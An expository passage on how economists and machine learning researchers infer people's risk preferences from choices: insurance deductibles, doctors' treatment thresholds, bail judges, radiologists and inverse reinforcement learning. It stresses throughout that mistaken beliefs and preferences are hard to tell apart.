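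Ericson and colleagues assumed that each person expected medical costs to follow a log-normal distribution, with a mean that could differ between people. They then worked out the best plan for each combination of expected costs and CARA risk aversion. Among buyers over 45, 20 percent chose Bronze Low, which was the best choice only for someone expecting costs of at most 383 dollars a year. Another 25 percent chose Silver High, which was the best choice only for someone expecting costs above about 1,070 dollars, however risk-averse they were. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that everyone perceived the same risk.

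The choices did not rule out the hypothesis that everyone had the same preferences. Two plans, Bronze Medium and Silver High, appealed only to older buyers with a risk aversion of at least 0.00093 per dollar. Together they had 40 percent of the older market, so at least 40 percent of older buyers must have been that risk-averse. But no plan appealed only to people below some level of risk aversion, so everyone could have shared the same high level. Among younger buyers, who faced lower premiums, almost any common level of risk aversion fitted the choices.

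The lower bound for older buyers is surprisingly high. Someone with CARA utility and a coefficient of 0.00093 would refuse the earlier coin toss to win 110 dollars or lose 100, and would also refuse an even chance of losing 750 dollars or winning any sum, however large. It is hard to believe that two in five older buyers are this risk averse, and the model's estimate of risk aversion may reflect some other influence on their choices.

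In the simplified version of the exchange's plans that Ericson and colleagues analysed, Gold had the same deductible and yearly maximum as Silver High, and patients paid a slightly smaller share of costs. Gold could save a patient at most about 310 dollars a year, but it cost the oldest buyers 1,392 dollars more. No combination of risk and preference explains choosing Gold over Silver High, yet 8 percent of buyers over 45 and 12 percent of younger ones did so. Ericson and colleagues excluded these buyers when they calculated the bounds. The actual plans had more complicated charges, so some of these buyers may have had good reasons for their choice, but others may have misunderstood what they were buying.

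### Using claims to fill in the risk

Most economists who study insurance use insurers' claims records to estimate how often people with given characteristics have a loss. They then assume that those people know this rate and act on it. Under this assumption, perceived risk is known, so a choice between two policies reveals risk aversion.

*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) shows how much estimates of risk aversion can depend on the assumption that households know their own risk. In one example, a household has a 5 percent chance of making a claim in the coming year and pays 200 dollars for a policy with a 1,000-dollar deductible. It would pay up to 50 dollars more to lower the deductible to 500 dollars, which would save it only 25 dollars on average (5 percent of 500). If the household knows its risk, it must be risk-averse, with a coefficient of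 0.0022 per dollar. But if it thinks its risk is 10 percent, it would pay the same 50 dollars even if it were risk-neutral. The actual claim rate is 5 percent in both cases, so claims data cannot distinguish risk aversion from an overestimate of risk.

Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, used this approach on a large set of car insurance contracts. They estimated the distribution of claim rates from actual claims, and the distribution of risk aversion from the deductibles and premiums people chose. They let drivers differ in both in ways the insurer could not observe, and allowed the two to be correlated. They found that most people were almost risk-neutral towards gambles of about 100 dollars. But the distribution was highly skewed, and in a 2005 version of the paper the average coefficient of relative risk aversion was in double digits when they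 used annual income as wealth. A minority with very high risk aversion can raise the average this much.

Cohen and Einav also found that people differed more in risk aversion than in risk, and that women were more risk-averse than men. If beliefs can be wrong, neither finding is necessarily about preferences, because the method attributes to preferences any difference in belief that the claims do not explain. Two risk-neutral drivers with the same 5 percent claim rate will choose differently if one of them thinks the rate is 10 percent, and the model will classify that driver as risk-averse. Similarly, women might choose lower deductibles because they expect more accidents than their records suggest.

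Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most home insurance customers chose low deductibles, although the extra premium was far above the expected saving. When he fitted a standard model to these choices, he got implausibly high estimates of risk aversion. Ericson and colleagues note that distorted beliefs could explain the same choices. Sydnor's customers may have paid so much because they greatly overestimated the chance of a claim.

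Even if people's beliefs are correct, a second problem remains, because a claim rate is an average. If 10 percent of a group have a loss, everyone may have faced a 10 percent risk, or a tenth of them may have been certain to have a loss and the rest certain not to. Comparing buyers with non-buyers helps only a little. If 6 percent of insured people and 2 percent of uninsured people have a loss, the two groups' risks must differ, but everyone could still have the same preferences, with those at higher risk buying insurance. If the insured had fewer losses than the uninsured, and everyone knew their own risk, preferences would have to differ. That conclusion doesn't hold if beliefs can be wrong, because low-risk people might buy insurance after overestimating their risk.

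Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming a mathematical form for the distribution of risk. Data on how many claims each person made can also help. Ericson and colleagues cite work by Aryal, Perrigne and Vuong showing that these data identify the model if claims follow a Poisson distribution, but knowing only whether a person made any claim is not enough.

### More than two deductibles

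Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households knew their claim rates, but allowed for the possibility that they acted as if the rates were different. They studied 4,170 American households that first bought both car and home insurance from the same company in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose deductibles for collisions, for other damage to its car (comprehensive cover), and for its home. They predicted each household's chance of a claim from more than a million yearly records for each kind of insurance. The average predicted chances were 6.9 percent for collisions, 2.1 percent for comprehensive cover and 8.4 percent for homes.

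Because each menu offered more than two deductibles, the choices can separate the curvature of utility from the probability a household acts on. In the earlier example, both households pay 50 dollars to lower the deductible from 1,000 to 500. The risk-neutral household that acts on a 10 percent risk will pay another 25 dollars to lower it from 500 to 250, while the risk-averse household that acts on 5 percent will pay only 18.61. As with half cover, risk aversion matters most for the largest losses, so it adds less to what the household will pay to reduce a loss that is already small.

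The researchers first assumed that all households had the same preferences. The table shows the chance on which the average household acted.

| Predicted chance of a claim | Chance the household acts on |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 5 percent | 11.1 percent |
| 7.5 percent | 13.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 15.6 percent |

When the model allowed for this distortion, the estimated coefficient of absolute risk aversion fell from 0.0129 to 0.00064 per dollar. A person with CARA utility and the higher coefficient would refuse an even chance of winning or losing if the loss were 55 dollars, however large the possible gain. At a wealth of 33,000 dollars, which Barseghyan and colleagues used elsewhere in their analysis, that coefficient implies relative risk aversion above 400. The distorted probabilities therefore account for most of the apparent risk aversion.

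The distortion persisted under most changes to the model, including allowing preferences to vary between households. The curvature estimates were less stable. Curvature almost disappeared when the researchers assumed constant relative risk aversion instead, and it more than doubled when they allowed for unobserved variation in preferences. This is not surprising, because the difference in the example was only about 6 dollars, while in the main model the noise in a household's comparison of two collision deductibles has a standard deviation of about 48 dollars. Thousands of choices can average out that noise, but the result then depends on having the right utility function and noise distribution.

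The shape of the distortion also helped to narrow down its cause. Ordinary loss aversion, which explained the refused coin toss, cannot explain the choice of deductible, because every premium and every deductible is a loss. Economists have proposed a version in which people feel losses relative to what they expected. It makes a household with a claim probability of μ act as if the probability were

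μ + Λ μ (1 − μ)

where Λ is the strength of loss aversion. To turn 2 percent into 8.3 percent, Λ would have to be about 3.2, but this would turn 10 percent into almost 39 percent, when the estimate was only 15.6. Barseghyan and colleagues rejected this explanation, along with a related theory of disappointment, as the sole cause. They concluded that probability weighting was important, but acknowledged that households might simply have overestimated their chances of a claim.

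In a further check, Barseghyan and colleagues let the probability each household acts on vary in ways that the observed characteristics did not explain. It varied much more between households than actual claim rates did, which may be a sign of mistaken beliefs. The variation was greatest for comprehensive cover, where claims are rarest, and they suggest that households may know more about risks they encounter more often. But households might also weight probabilities in very different ways, and the check can't separate this from mistaken beliefs.

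### Weighting or mistaken belief

Choices about a single policy cannot distinguish probability weighting from mistaken beliefs. In a separate paper on the two explanations, Barseghyan and colleagues propose looking at two policies together. A person with mistaken beliefs gives each loss the same probability whatever her deductibles are. Under rank-dependent weighting, the decision weight on a loss depends on whether it is the worst possible outcome, and changing a deductible can change which outcome is worst.

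Suppose a person faces two possible losses, each with a probability of 9.1 percent, and ignores the chance that both happen. The weighting function that Barseghyan and colleagues used in their simulations gives a probability of 9.1 percent a weight of 14.7 percent, and the combined probability of 18.2 percent a weight of 19.0 percent. The loss with the larger deductible therefore gets a weight of 14.7 percent, and the other gets the remaining 4.2 percent.

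If both deductibles are 500 dollars, raising the first to 1,000 dollars makes that loss the worst outcome, so she weights the extra 500 dollars at 14.7 percent. The increase is as bad as paying about 74 dollars, before allowing for curvature. Lowering the first deductible to 250 dollars instead makes that loss the milder one, so she weights the 250 dollars she saves at only 4.2 percent and values the reduction at about 11 dollars. A person who mistakenly believed that each loss had a 14.7 percent chance would value the reduction at about 37 dollars. Weighting probabilities by rank therefore gives a person a reason to keep her deductibles equal that mistaken beliefs do not.

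Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 people who weighted probabilities and 5,000 who had mistaken beliefs. Each person chose among four deductibles for each of two losses. The correlation between a person's two deductibles was 0.70 with probability weighting and 0.05 with mistaken beliefs. They then fitted the mistaken-beliefs model to the choices of the people who weighted probabilities, to see whether different parameters could reproduce the high correlation. The best fit gave a correlation of only 0.03.

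These were simulations, and real households could choose matching deductibles for other reasons. Some may pick 500 dollars for everything because it is simple, or because an agent recommends it. The test also works only if households consider their policies together. In their study of the 4,170 households, the same researchers assumed that households consider each policy separately, partly because psychologists have found that people often make decisions this way. If that assumption is right, each policy is again a single loss, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

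### Asking people what they expect

Claims-based studies assume that people's beliefs about risk are correct. Manski argues that when researchers do not know whether this is true, they can ask people what they expect. He recommends asking for a percent chance, because numbers are easier to compare between people and check against what happens than answers like "fairly likely". Researchers can use the answers to replace the assumption or to test it.

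An economist who assumes that people know their actual risk can mistake an overestimate of that risk for risk aversion. Suppose one of the men who overestimated their chance of a burglary pays 80 dollars for a policy that pays 500 dollars after a burglary. If he believes the chance is 5 percent, the actual rate, he has paid more than three times the policy's expected value of 25 dollars and must be very risk-averse. If he believes it is 16 percent, the survey's average answer, the policy's expected value to him is 80 dollars and he need not be risk-averse.

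The main dispute is whether people believe the answers they give. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, and some answers, such as the teenagers' forecasts of early death, are hard to take literally. Manski replies that distrust of survey answers doesn't justify assuming that people's beliefs are correct, since there may be even less evidence for that. This is a fair reply to anyone who would otherwise make that assumption, but it doesn't show that people act on the numbers they report. Paying people for accuracy may make them think harder, but Tsakas showed that the payment can also distort their answers.

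Ericson and colleagues accept that beliefs are often wrong, but they rely on menus partly because, they say, beliefs may be difficult to elicit. In health insurance, for example, a buyer would have to report her chances of having 500, 5,000 or 50,000 dollars in medical costs in a year, and many people don't know what treatment costs. Even if she is right about her health, she might be wrong about what her policy covers.

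Survey answers can help explain insurance choices when researchers combine them with data on the deductibles offered and the claims made. Suppose a household's choices among three deductibles imply that it acts on a 10 percent risk of a claim, while similar households make claims 5 percent of the time. If the household says its risk is 10 percent, a mistaken belief is the simplest explanation. If it says 5 percent, it may know its risk but give that risk extra weight when choosing, or it may have repeated a figure that it doesn't use.

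## Treat-or-not decisions under an uncertain diagnosis

A doctor may have to decide whether to treat a patient with chest pain for a heart attack before she knows whether he is having one. If an analyst can work out each patient's risk from the records, he can infer from the doctor's decisions how high the risk must be before she treats. Inverse decision theory uses this threshold to infer how she weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment. The inference is right only if she and the analyst agree about the risk. Economists make the same assumption about insurance customers when they use claims to estimate the risk those customers perceive.

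### From four costs to one threshold

The doctor's decision can turn out in four ways, each with a loss that may combine harm to the patient's health with money. Suppose that the loss is 0 for leaving a healthy patient untreated, 2 for treating a healthy patient, 5 for treating a sick patient and 23 for leaving a sick patient untreated. If the probability of disease is q, the expected loss is 5q + 2(1 − q) from treating and 23q from not treating. Treating is at least as good as not treating when 18q ≥ 2(1 − q), that is, when q is at least 0.1.

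More generally, let F be the extra cost of treating a healthy patient instead of leaving her alone (2 in the example), and let M be the extra cost of leaving a sick patient untreated instead of treating her (18). The best rule is to treat when q M ≥ (1 − q) F, or equivalently when

q ≥ c, where c = F / (F + M)

This is the inequality from the refused bet, with a disease in place of the loss. If the right decision is always better than the wrong one, c lies between zero and one. A missed case is then (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false alarm, or 9 times as bad when c is 0.1.

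Laidlaw and Russell prove that an analyst can replace the four costs with a cost of c for a false alarm, 1 − c for a miss and 0 for a correct decision, without changing which of two treatment rules is better. In the example, a rule's original expected cost is 20 times its expected cost on the simpler scale, plus an amount that is the same for every rule.

We therefore can't infer the constant or the scale from the doctor's decisions. If the disease became 100 units worse for treated and untreated patients alike, M would still be 18 and she would treat the same people. Her threshold reflects how much she thinks treatment helps, not how bad she thinks the disease is. It also depends on a second belief, because a doctor who doubts that the treatment works sees less difference between treating a sick patient and not treating her. A high threshold may mean that she dislikes unnecessary treatment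 or that she doubts the drug works.

### Working backwards from accepted practice

In *Inverse decision theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) started from an accepted medical procedure and looked for all the losses under which it would be the best one. They studied precancer of the cervix. Under the standard of care, a woman with a positive Pap smear had a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), then a biopsy if the colposcopy was positive, and treatment if the biopsy was positive.

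In the conference abstract *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio* (2004), Swartz, Cox and colleagues assumed that the standard of care was optimal and solved for the costs that would make it so. They took the accuracy of each test from earlier studies and a sample of 624 women. Skipping the biopsy and treating every woman with a positive colposcopy would be better only if treating a healthy woman cost less than 1.4 times as much as the biopsy. They also found that the ratio of costs to benefits was at least 0.0862. If this is the ratio F/M, a missed case could count for at most about 11.6 times as much as a false alarm.

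These are bounds on the priorities of an ideal decision-maker who chose the standard of care, and they mean little if the standard was not the best choice. In the 2006 paper, the five researchers found evidence in favour of the standard. In Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, the same five concluded that it was probably not optimal, and that doctors should take a confirmatory biopsy from every woman with a positive Pap smear. For such cases, they suggest using the method to test the procedure rather than to measure anyone's preferences, by finding the losses that would justify the procedure and asking whether any reasonable person could hold them.

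### How many patients an analyst needs

Laidlaw and Russell study a single doctor who treats every patient at or above a risk threshold and nobody below it. The analyst knows each patient's risk and picks any threshold that fits all the doctor's decisions. If the doctor treats a patient at 11 percent but doesn't treat one at 9 percent, her threshold lies between those two risks, so the analyst needs to see patients close to the threshold on both sides to locate it precisely.

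Let ε be the largest error the analyst will accept, δ the chance of exceeding it, and p the density of patients near the threshold, so that at least a share pε of patients falls within ε above it and another such share within ε below it. The analyst has enough patients when their number is at least

ln(2/δ) / (p ε)

Suppose the true threshold is 10 percent and the analyst wants to be within two percentage points of it with 95 percent confidence. If 4 percent of patients have a risk between 8 and 10 percent, and another 4 percent have a risk between 10 and 12 percent, then pε is 0.04 and the formula gives 3.69/0.04, or 93 patients. With 93 patients, the chance that a given band is empty is below 2.5 percent, so the chance that at least one is empty is below 5 percent. If only 0.2 percent of patients fell in each band, the analyst would need 1,845 patients. Even an error of two points leaves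 considerable doubt about the doctor's priorities, because thresholds of 8 and 12 percent correspond to weights of 11.5 and 7.3 on a missed case.

Laidlaw and Russell prove a lower bound of ln(1/2δ) / (8pε) patients, about 7 here. With fewer, any method will miss the target too often for at least one doctor and set of patients. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 13 in this example, but both grow in the same way as patients near the threshold become scarcer.

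When a perfect test settles every diagnosis, each patient's risk is zero or one. A doctor with a threshold of 1 percent will then treat exactly the same people as one with a threshold of 99 percent, so no number of decisions will distinguish them. Uncertainty makes it possible to learn preferences in this setting, although researchers had expected it to make them harder to learn. A clinic whose patients all have risks below 5 percent or above 30 percent is an intermediate case. Its records show only that the threshold lies between those two values, so they partially identify the weight on a missed case, which could be anything from 2.3 to 19.

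The sample sizes are small because the model allows for no noise in the doctor's decisions. If she mistakenly treats a patient at 3 percent and then turns away one at 9 percent, no threshold fits all her decisions.

### A doctor who ignores some information

A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the electrocardiogram (ECG). An analyst who knows this can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and find the doctor's threshold on that scale. Laidlaw and Russell show that the same formula for the number of patients then applies, provided that raising the threshold never adds patients to treatment.

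If the analyst wrongly assumes that the doctor uses the ECG, the error can be large. Suppose a group of patients has a 12 percent risk of a heart attack, judging by blood pressure and heart rate. The ECG would show that a quarter of them have a 42 percent risk and the rest only 2 percent. A doctor with a threshold of 10 percent who ignores the ECG treats them all. The analyst sees her treating people with a 2 percent risk and concludes that she weighs a missed heart attack at least 49 times as heavily as a false alarm. From the 12 percent risk she acted on, he could conclude only that the weight is at least 7.3.

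When the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, he has to infer this along with her threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that he can do so under a further condition, which rules out cases where a rule based on other information matches her decisions at her actual threshold but would not match them at a different one. They also give an example in which the threshold cannot be identified without this condition. Halving the error takes about four times as many patients, compared with twice as many when he knows what she ignores, and the number needed also rises with the number of rules she might be using. But if she relies on only a few measurements, the number of patients needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements available.

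These results hold only if the doctor makes the best possible use of whatever information she looks at. Laidlaw and Russell also considered a weaker assumption, that her decisions are close to the best achievable. Under that assumption, even unlimited data do not identify her threshold.

### A doctor who misjudges the risk

Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that an analyst rarely knows the true probabilities, but note that statisticians have many methods for estimating them. Better estimates of the true risk won't help, though, if the doctor acts on a different estimate.

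Suppose a doctor starts to treat at a true risk of 10 percent, where the odds of disease are 1/9. If her beliefs are correct, she weighs a missed case 9 times as heavily as a false alarm. A second doctor starts to treat at the same true risk but doubles the odds for every patient. She thinks the odds at that point are 2/9, which is a risk of 2/11, or about 18 percent, so she weighs a missed case only 4.5 times as heavily as a false alarm. Because both doctors treat the same patients, their decisions identify only the weight multiplied by the factor by which the doctor exaggerates the odds, which is 9 for both. A doctor who exaggerates the odds ninefold and thinks a miss is no worse than a false alarm would also treat the same patients.

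A doctor could easily act as if a patient's odds of disease were twice their true value. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the test evidence. If the doctor trained in a hospital where the odds of disease were twice as high as where she works now, and she still uses that hospital's figure, she will overestimate every patient's odds by a factor of two, however well she reads the tests. Probability weighting would have the same effect on the decisions of a doctor who knows that the risk is 10 percent but acts as if it were 18, which roughly doubles the odds.

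Consistent decisions would also not be evidence that her beliefs about risk are accurate. As long as her perceived risk rises with the true risk, some threshold on the true risk will fit all her decisions, whether she exaggerates all risks or only the small ones.

As in the earlier examples, accurate information would distinguish the two doctors. If both had a reliable risk calculator, only the second would stop treating patients whose risk is between 10 and 18 percent. An automatic alert based on a weight of 9 would prompt her to treat these patients, even though on reflection she would choose not to.

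The same problem affects Laidlaw and Russell's proposed fairness test, which compares a doctor's treatment thresholds for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. If she treats insured patients once their true risk of a heart attack reaches 10 percent, but uninsured patients only once it reaches 18 percent, she seems to care half as much about missing a heart attack in the uninsured. But she might care equally about both groups and underestimate uninsured patients' odds of a heart attack by half. Uninsured patients get worse care either way, but a better estimate of their risk would correct this only if underestimation were the cause.

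### The signal-detection criterion

Psychologists and radiologists often study such decisions with signal detection theory, which treats an examiner's ability to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones separately from her readiness to call someone sick. The simplest version sums up the evidence about each patient in one number. This number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and its mean is zero for healthy patients and d′ for sick ones. An examiner with a higher d′ is better at telling the two groups apart.

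Let p now be the share of patients the examiner believes are sick. She minimises expected cost by calling a patient sick when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a sick patient as from a healthy one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

A researcher who knows which patients were really sick can calculate two rates, the share of sick patients she caught (H) and the share of healthy patients she wrongly called sick (A). Writing z for the function that turns a share into a number of standard deviations, the model gives

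d′ = z(H) − z(A)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(A)] / 2 = ln(β) / d′

These two equations identify d′ and β, but β is a product of the odds the examiner assigns to disease and the costs she attaches to errors. Suppose an examiner with a d′ of 1.5 correctly believes that 20 percent of her patients are sick, and gives a missed case 9 times the weight of a false alarm. Her β is 4/9, and she diagnoses disease in 90 percent of the sick patients and 42 percent of the healthy ones. A colleague with the same d′ believes that a third of the patients are sick, which doubles the odds, but gives a missed case only 4.5 times the weight of a false alarm. Her β is also 4/9, so she diagnoses disease in the same percentages of sick and healthy patients as the first examiner.

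*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* used this method to compare six examiners who judged from ultrasound images whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. The best had a d′ of 2.52, and the two weakest had 0.97 and 0.83. The two weakest had negative criteria, meaning they were more inclined to call a growth malignant, and the other four had positive criteria. In the simple model, a low d′ pushes a criterion further from zero but cannot change its sign. If the estimates are right, the weakest examiners must therefore have been more worried than their colleagues about missing a cancer, or thought cancer more common, but the method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

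### Outcomes for only one of the two decisions

Signal detection analysis requires knowing whether each patient has the condition, but the decision often prevents anyone from finding out. The same problem arises in bail decisions. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, the defendant will in practice always appear in court, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out. Nobody then learns whether he would have appeared if the judge had released him. An analyst can therefore compare the judge's decisions with outcomes only for the defendants she released.

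*Man and machine* (2026) warns that the obvious remedy, assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, fails if judges also use information that the records lack. There is good evidence that they do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, compared the court data with the reasons that judges wrote down. In one case, the judge granted a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction, which the data did not show. Other judges relied on details that came up only at the hearing, and some puzzling decisions were errors on the form.

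*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) considers losses that depend on what would have happened under each possible decision, as when a judge regrets detaining someone who would have come to court anyway. Even if the records contain everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, an analyst can identify the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome.

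Courts sometimes provide a partial answer by assigning cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 percent of a group of defendants, and 9 percent of the whole group are released and fail to appear. Lenient judges who receive similar defendants release 90 percent, and 18 percent of the whole group are released and fail to appear. If everyone were released, between 18 and 28 percent of the group would fail to appear, depending on how many of the remaining 10 percent did. Subtracting the 9 percent who failed after the strict judge released them leaves between 9 and 19 percent of the group. She detained 40 percent, so between 22.5 and 47.5 percent of the people she detained would have failed to appear. Without data from the lenient judges, the upper limit would be 100 percent.

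### Bail judges in New York

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) uses bounds of this kind to test whether judges predict risk accurately. A judge with accurate beliefs releases defendants whose risk, given everything she knows, is below her threshold. In any group, average risk must therefore be at most the threshold among the people she releases and at least the threshold among those she detains. Suppose the strict judge in the example applies the same threshold to another group, and 50 percent of the defendants she releases from it fail to appear. Her threshold would have to be at least 50 percent for the second group and at most 47.5 percent for the first. No single threshold meets both conditions, so she must be ranking defendants wrongly.

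The test requires some information about the detained, because without it the analyst could not rule out that the judge knew exactly who would fail to appear and detained those people. It also requires that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how much she minds each kind of error. If every characteristic could change her threshold, the analyst could explain any pattern of decisions by choosing suitable thresholds. The analyst does not need to know the judge's actual threshold or what she learned in the courtroom.

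Rambachan applied the test to pretrial decisions in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The main sample had about 569,000 cases and 265 judges. The analysis focused on the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000. Grouping defendants by every recorded characteristic would have left about four cases per group, so Rambachan used a machine learning model to predict each defendant's risk from the decisions of other judges, then grouped them into ten levels of predicted risk.

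| What may affect the judge's threshold | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The conclusion that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes is based on the corrected figures. It applies only to the 25 busiest judges, and it is a lower limit because a judge can predict badly and still pass the test. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that the largest violations all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, but that every judge passed when they tested only the middle of the range.

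The data also show the direction of the mistakes. Suppose a judge releases low-risk defendants until their true risk reaches 20 percent and high-risk defendants until it reaches 50 percent, and she gives each kind of error the same weight in both groups. The true odds at these two points are 1/4 and 1, but she must perceive them as equal. Her ratio of perceived to true odds is therefore four times as high in the low-risk group as in the high-risk group, regardless of how she weighs one kind of error against the other. She reacts too little to differences in risk, as New York judges did where the estimates were informative.

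But the comparison does not show how high her risk estimates are overall. She may be right about low-risk defendants and underestimate high-risk ones, or be right about high-risk defendants and overestimate low-risk ones. A judge who doubled everyone's odds would still rank all defendants correctly and pass the test. With outcome data of this kind, we can therefore detect mistakes that vary across cases, but we cannot distinguish the doctor with a weight of 9 from the doctor with a weight of 4.5.

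The assumption about what affects a judge's threshold is also open to doubt. Rambachan and Ludwig say their conclusion might not hold if unrecorded family circumstances made a defendant both more likely to miss court and more harmful to detain. For example, a single mother might find it hard to get to court, and detaining her might do more harm to her children. A judge who released her despite a high risk that she would miss court would be acting on values, but the test could count the release as a mistake. Judges may also care about new crimes, although the New York system asked them to consider only whether a defendant would appear. When the researchers counted missed appearances and new arrests as one outcome, at least 64 percent of the 25 judges failed the test. When they allowed judges to weigh missed appearances, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, at least 20 percent failed.

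Whether an algorithm should replace these judges depends on how the policymaker weighs unnecessary detention against missed appearances, as well as on the predictions. Rambachan estimates that replacing the judges only where they made mistakes, at the extremes of predicted risk, would never make matters worse and could improve the worst-case result by up to 20 percent. Replacing all their decisions could lower that result by up to 25 percent, depending on the policymaker's weights. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used a different method to handle outcomes seen only after release. They found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation.

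### Radiologists' skill and preferences

Radiologists reading chest X-rays for pneumonia face the problem in reverse, because outcomes are most visible for the patients they did not diagnose. A patient whose pneumonia they miss may come back sicker, but a patient who takes antibiotics without needing them gets better and appears to have been treated successfully.

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) used the quasi-random assignment of patients to radiologists to study why some diagnose pneumonia more often than others. Chan reported in *Selection with Skills* that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also had a higher rate of missed cases among the patients they cleared. Economists had usually attributed differences in diagnosis rates to preferences, but if radiologists differed only in preferences, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases,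 because they would catch every case their stricter colleagues caught and some others.

Differences in skill can produce this pattern even when preferences are the same. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and both weigh a miss 9 times as heavily as a false alarm. In the signal-detection model, a radiologist with a d′ of 3 diagnoses 153 patients and misses 7 cases, while one with a d′ of 2 diagnoses 227 and misses 16. The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more people because she is less sure who is sick and wants to avoid misses.

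Random assignment helps the analyst infer the false alarms that the data don't show, because it gives both radiologists about the same share of sick patients. If 100 of the second radiologist's patients had pneumonia and she missed 16, she caught 84, so the other 143 of her 227 diagnoses were false alarms. In practice the number of sick patients is uncertain, which is one reason Chan and colleagues describe skill and preferences as partially identified without further assumptions.

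Using a fuller model, Chan and colleagues estimated that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists choose lower thresholds for this reason. Skill explained 39 percent of the variation in diagnoses and, according to the trade publication Health Imaging, 78 percent of the variation in misses. Health Imaging put the number of X-rays at 4.67 million. Both percentages depend on the model as well as on random assignment.

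The distinction matters for policy because a guideline that makes all radiologists diagnose at the same rate would treat a lack of skill as a difference in preferences. If the second radiologist had to cut her diagnoses from 227 to 153, her misses would rise from 16 to about 26. Chan and colleagues found that policies to improve skill did better than uniform guidelines.

The estimated weight that radiologists give a miss still depends on what they believe about the disease. In the example, both radiologists would make the same diagnoses if they thought the odds of pneumonia were twice the true odds and gave a miss a weight of 4.5.

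## Inverse reinforcement learning from observed actions

Machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer preferences from sequences of choices in which one choice can affect the next. Many risky choices are like this, because a person who gets hurt today has different options tomorrow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. In IRL, the program observes someone else's actions and infers which rewards would explain them. Inverse decision theory is the simpler case in which decisions don't affect later ones. A doctor's decisions come close to this case, because her decision about one patient rarely changes which patient she sees next.

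Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips to infer what Google Maps users want from a route. Economists mainly want to predict how people will respond to a new policy, while machine learning researchers mainly want to train programs using skilled people's behavior. Both groups usually assume they know what the chooser believes.

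### A courier on an icy road

Both fields describe the chooser's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a choice of actions in each state, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every state, and a discount factor between zero and one makes later rewards count for less.

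Suppose a courier starts each day either well or injured. When she is well, an app offers her a delivery on an icy road. She will be well tomorrow if she refuses, but may be injured if she accepts. When she is injured, she can rest or do desk work, and either way she is well the next day. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a reward tomorrow is worth 90 percent as much to her as the same reward today.

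Her policy is the probability that she takes each action in each state. She accepts the delivery on 73 percent of the days when she is well and does desk work on half of the days when she is injured. An observer who wants to infer her rewards will learn these percentages by watching her for long enough.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward she can expect from that state onwards. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. As in a logit model, the log-odds of accepting equal the difference in worth between accepting and refusing, divided by the noise scale σ. Choices identify rewards only relative to σ, so the examples here set σ to 1. If accepting is worth 1 more than refusing, she then accepts with a probability of about 73%.

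Economists attribute the noise to temporary influences that the courier feels and the observer cannot see. In the most common machine learning version, she receives a bonus for the randomness of her policy. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that with suitable scaling the two versions lead to the same policy, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any record of states and actions. In both versions, the value of a state includes what she gains from the noise.

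### Many rewards for one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 for agents who always choose the best action. They knew that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is the same for every action in every state fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. To get a single answer, they picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The choice among rewards that fit the data therefore comes from the analyst's rule.

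Noise rules out the constant reward, because a courier with nothing to gain or lose would accept half the time. It leaves many other rewards standing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of them. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′, and γ the discount factor. Their Theorem 1 concerns the formula

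R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where R is the reward, V is the value function, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The observer knows π and T and may choose any number whatever for the value of each state. The formula then gives exactly one reward function that makes the observed policy optimal and gives the states those values.

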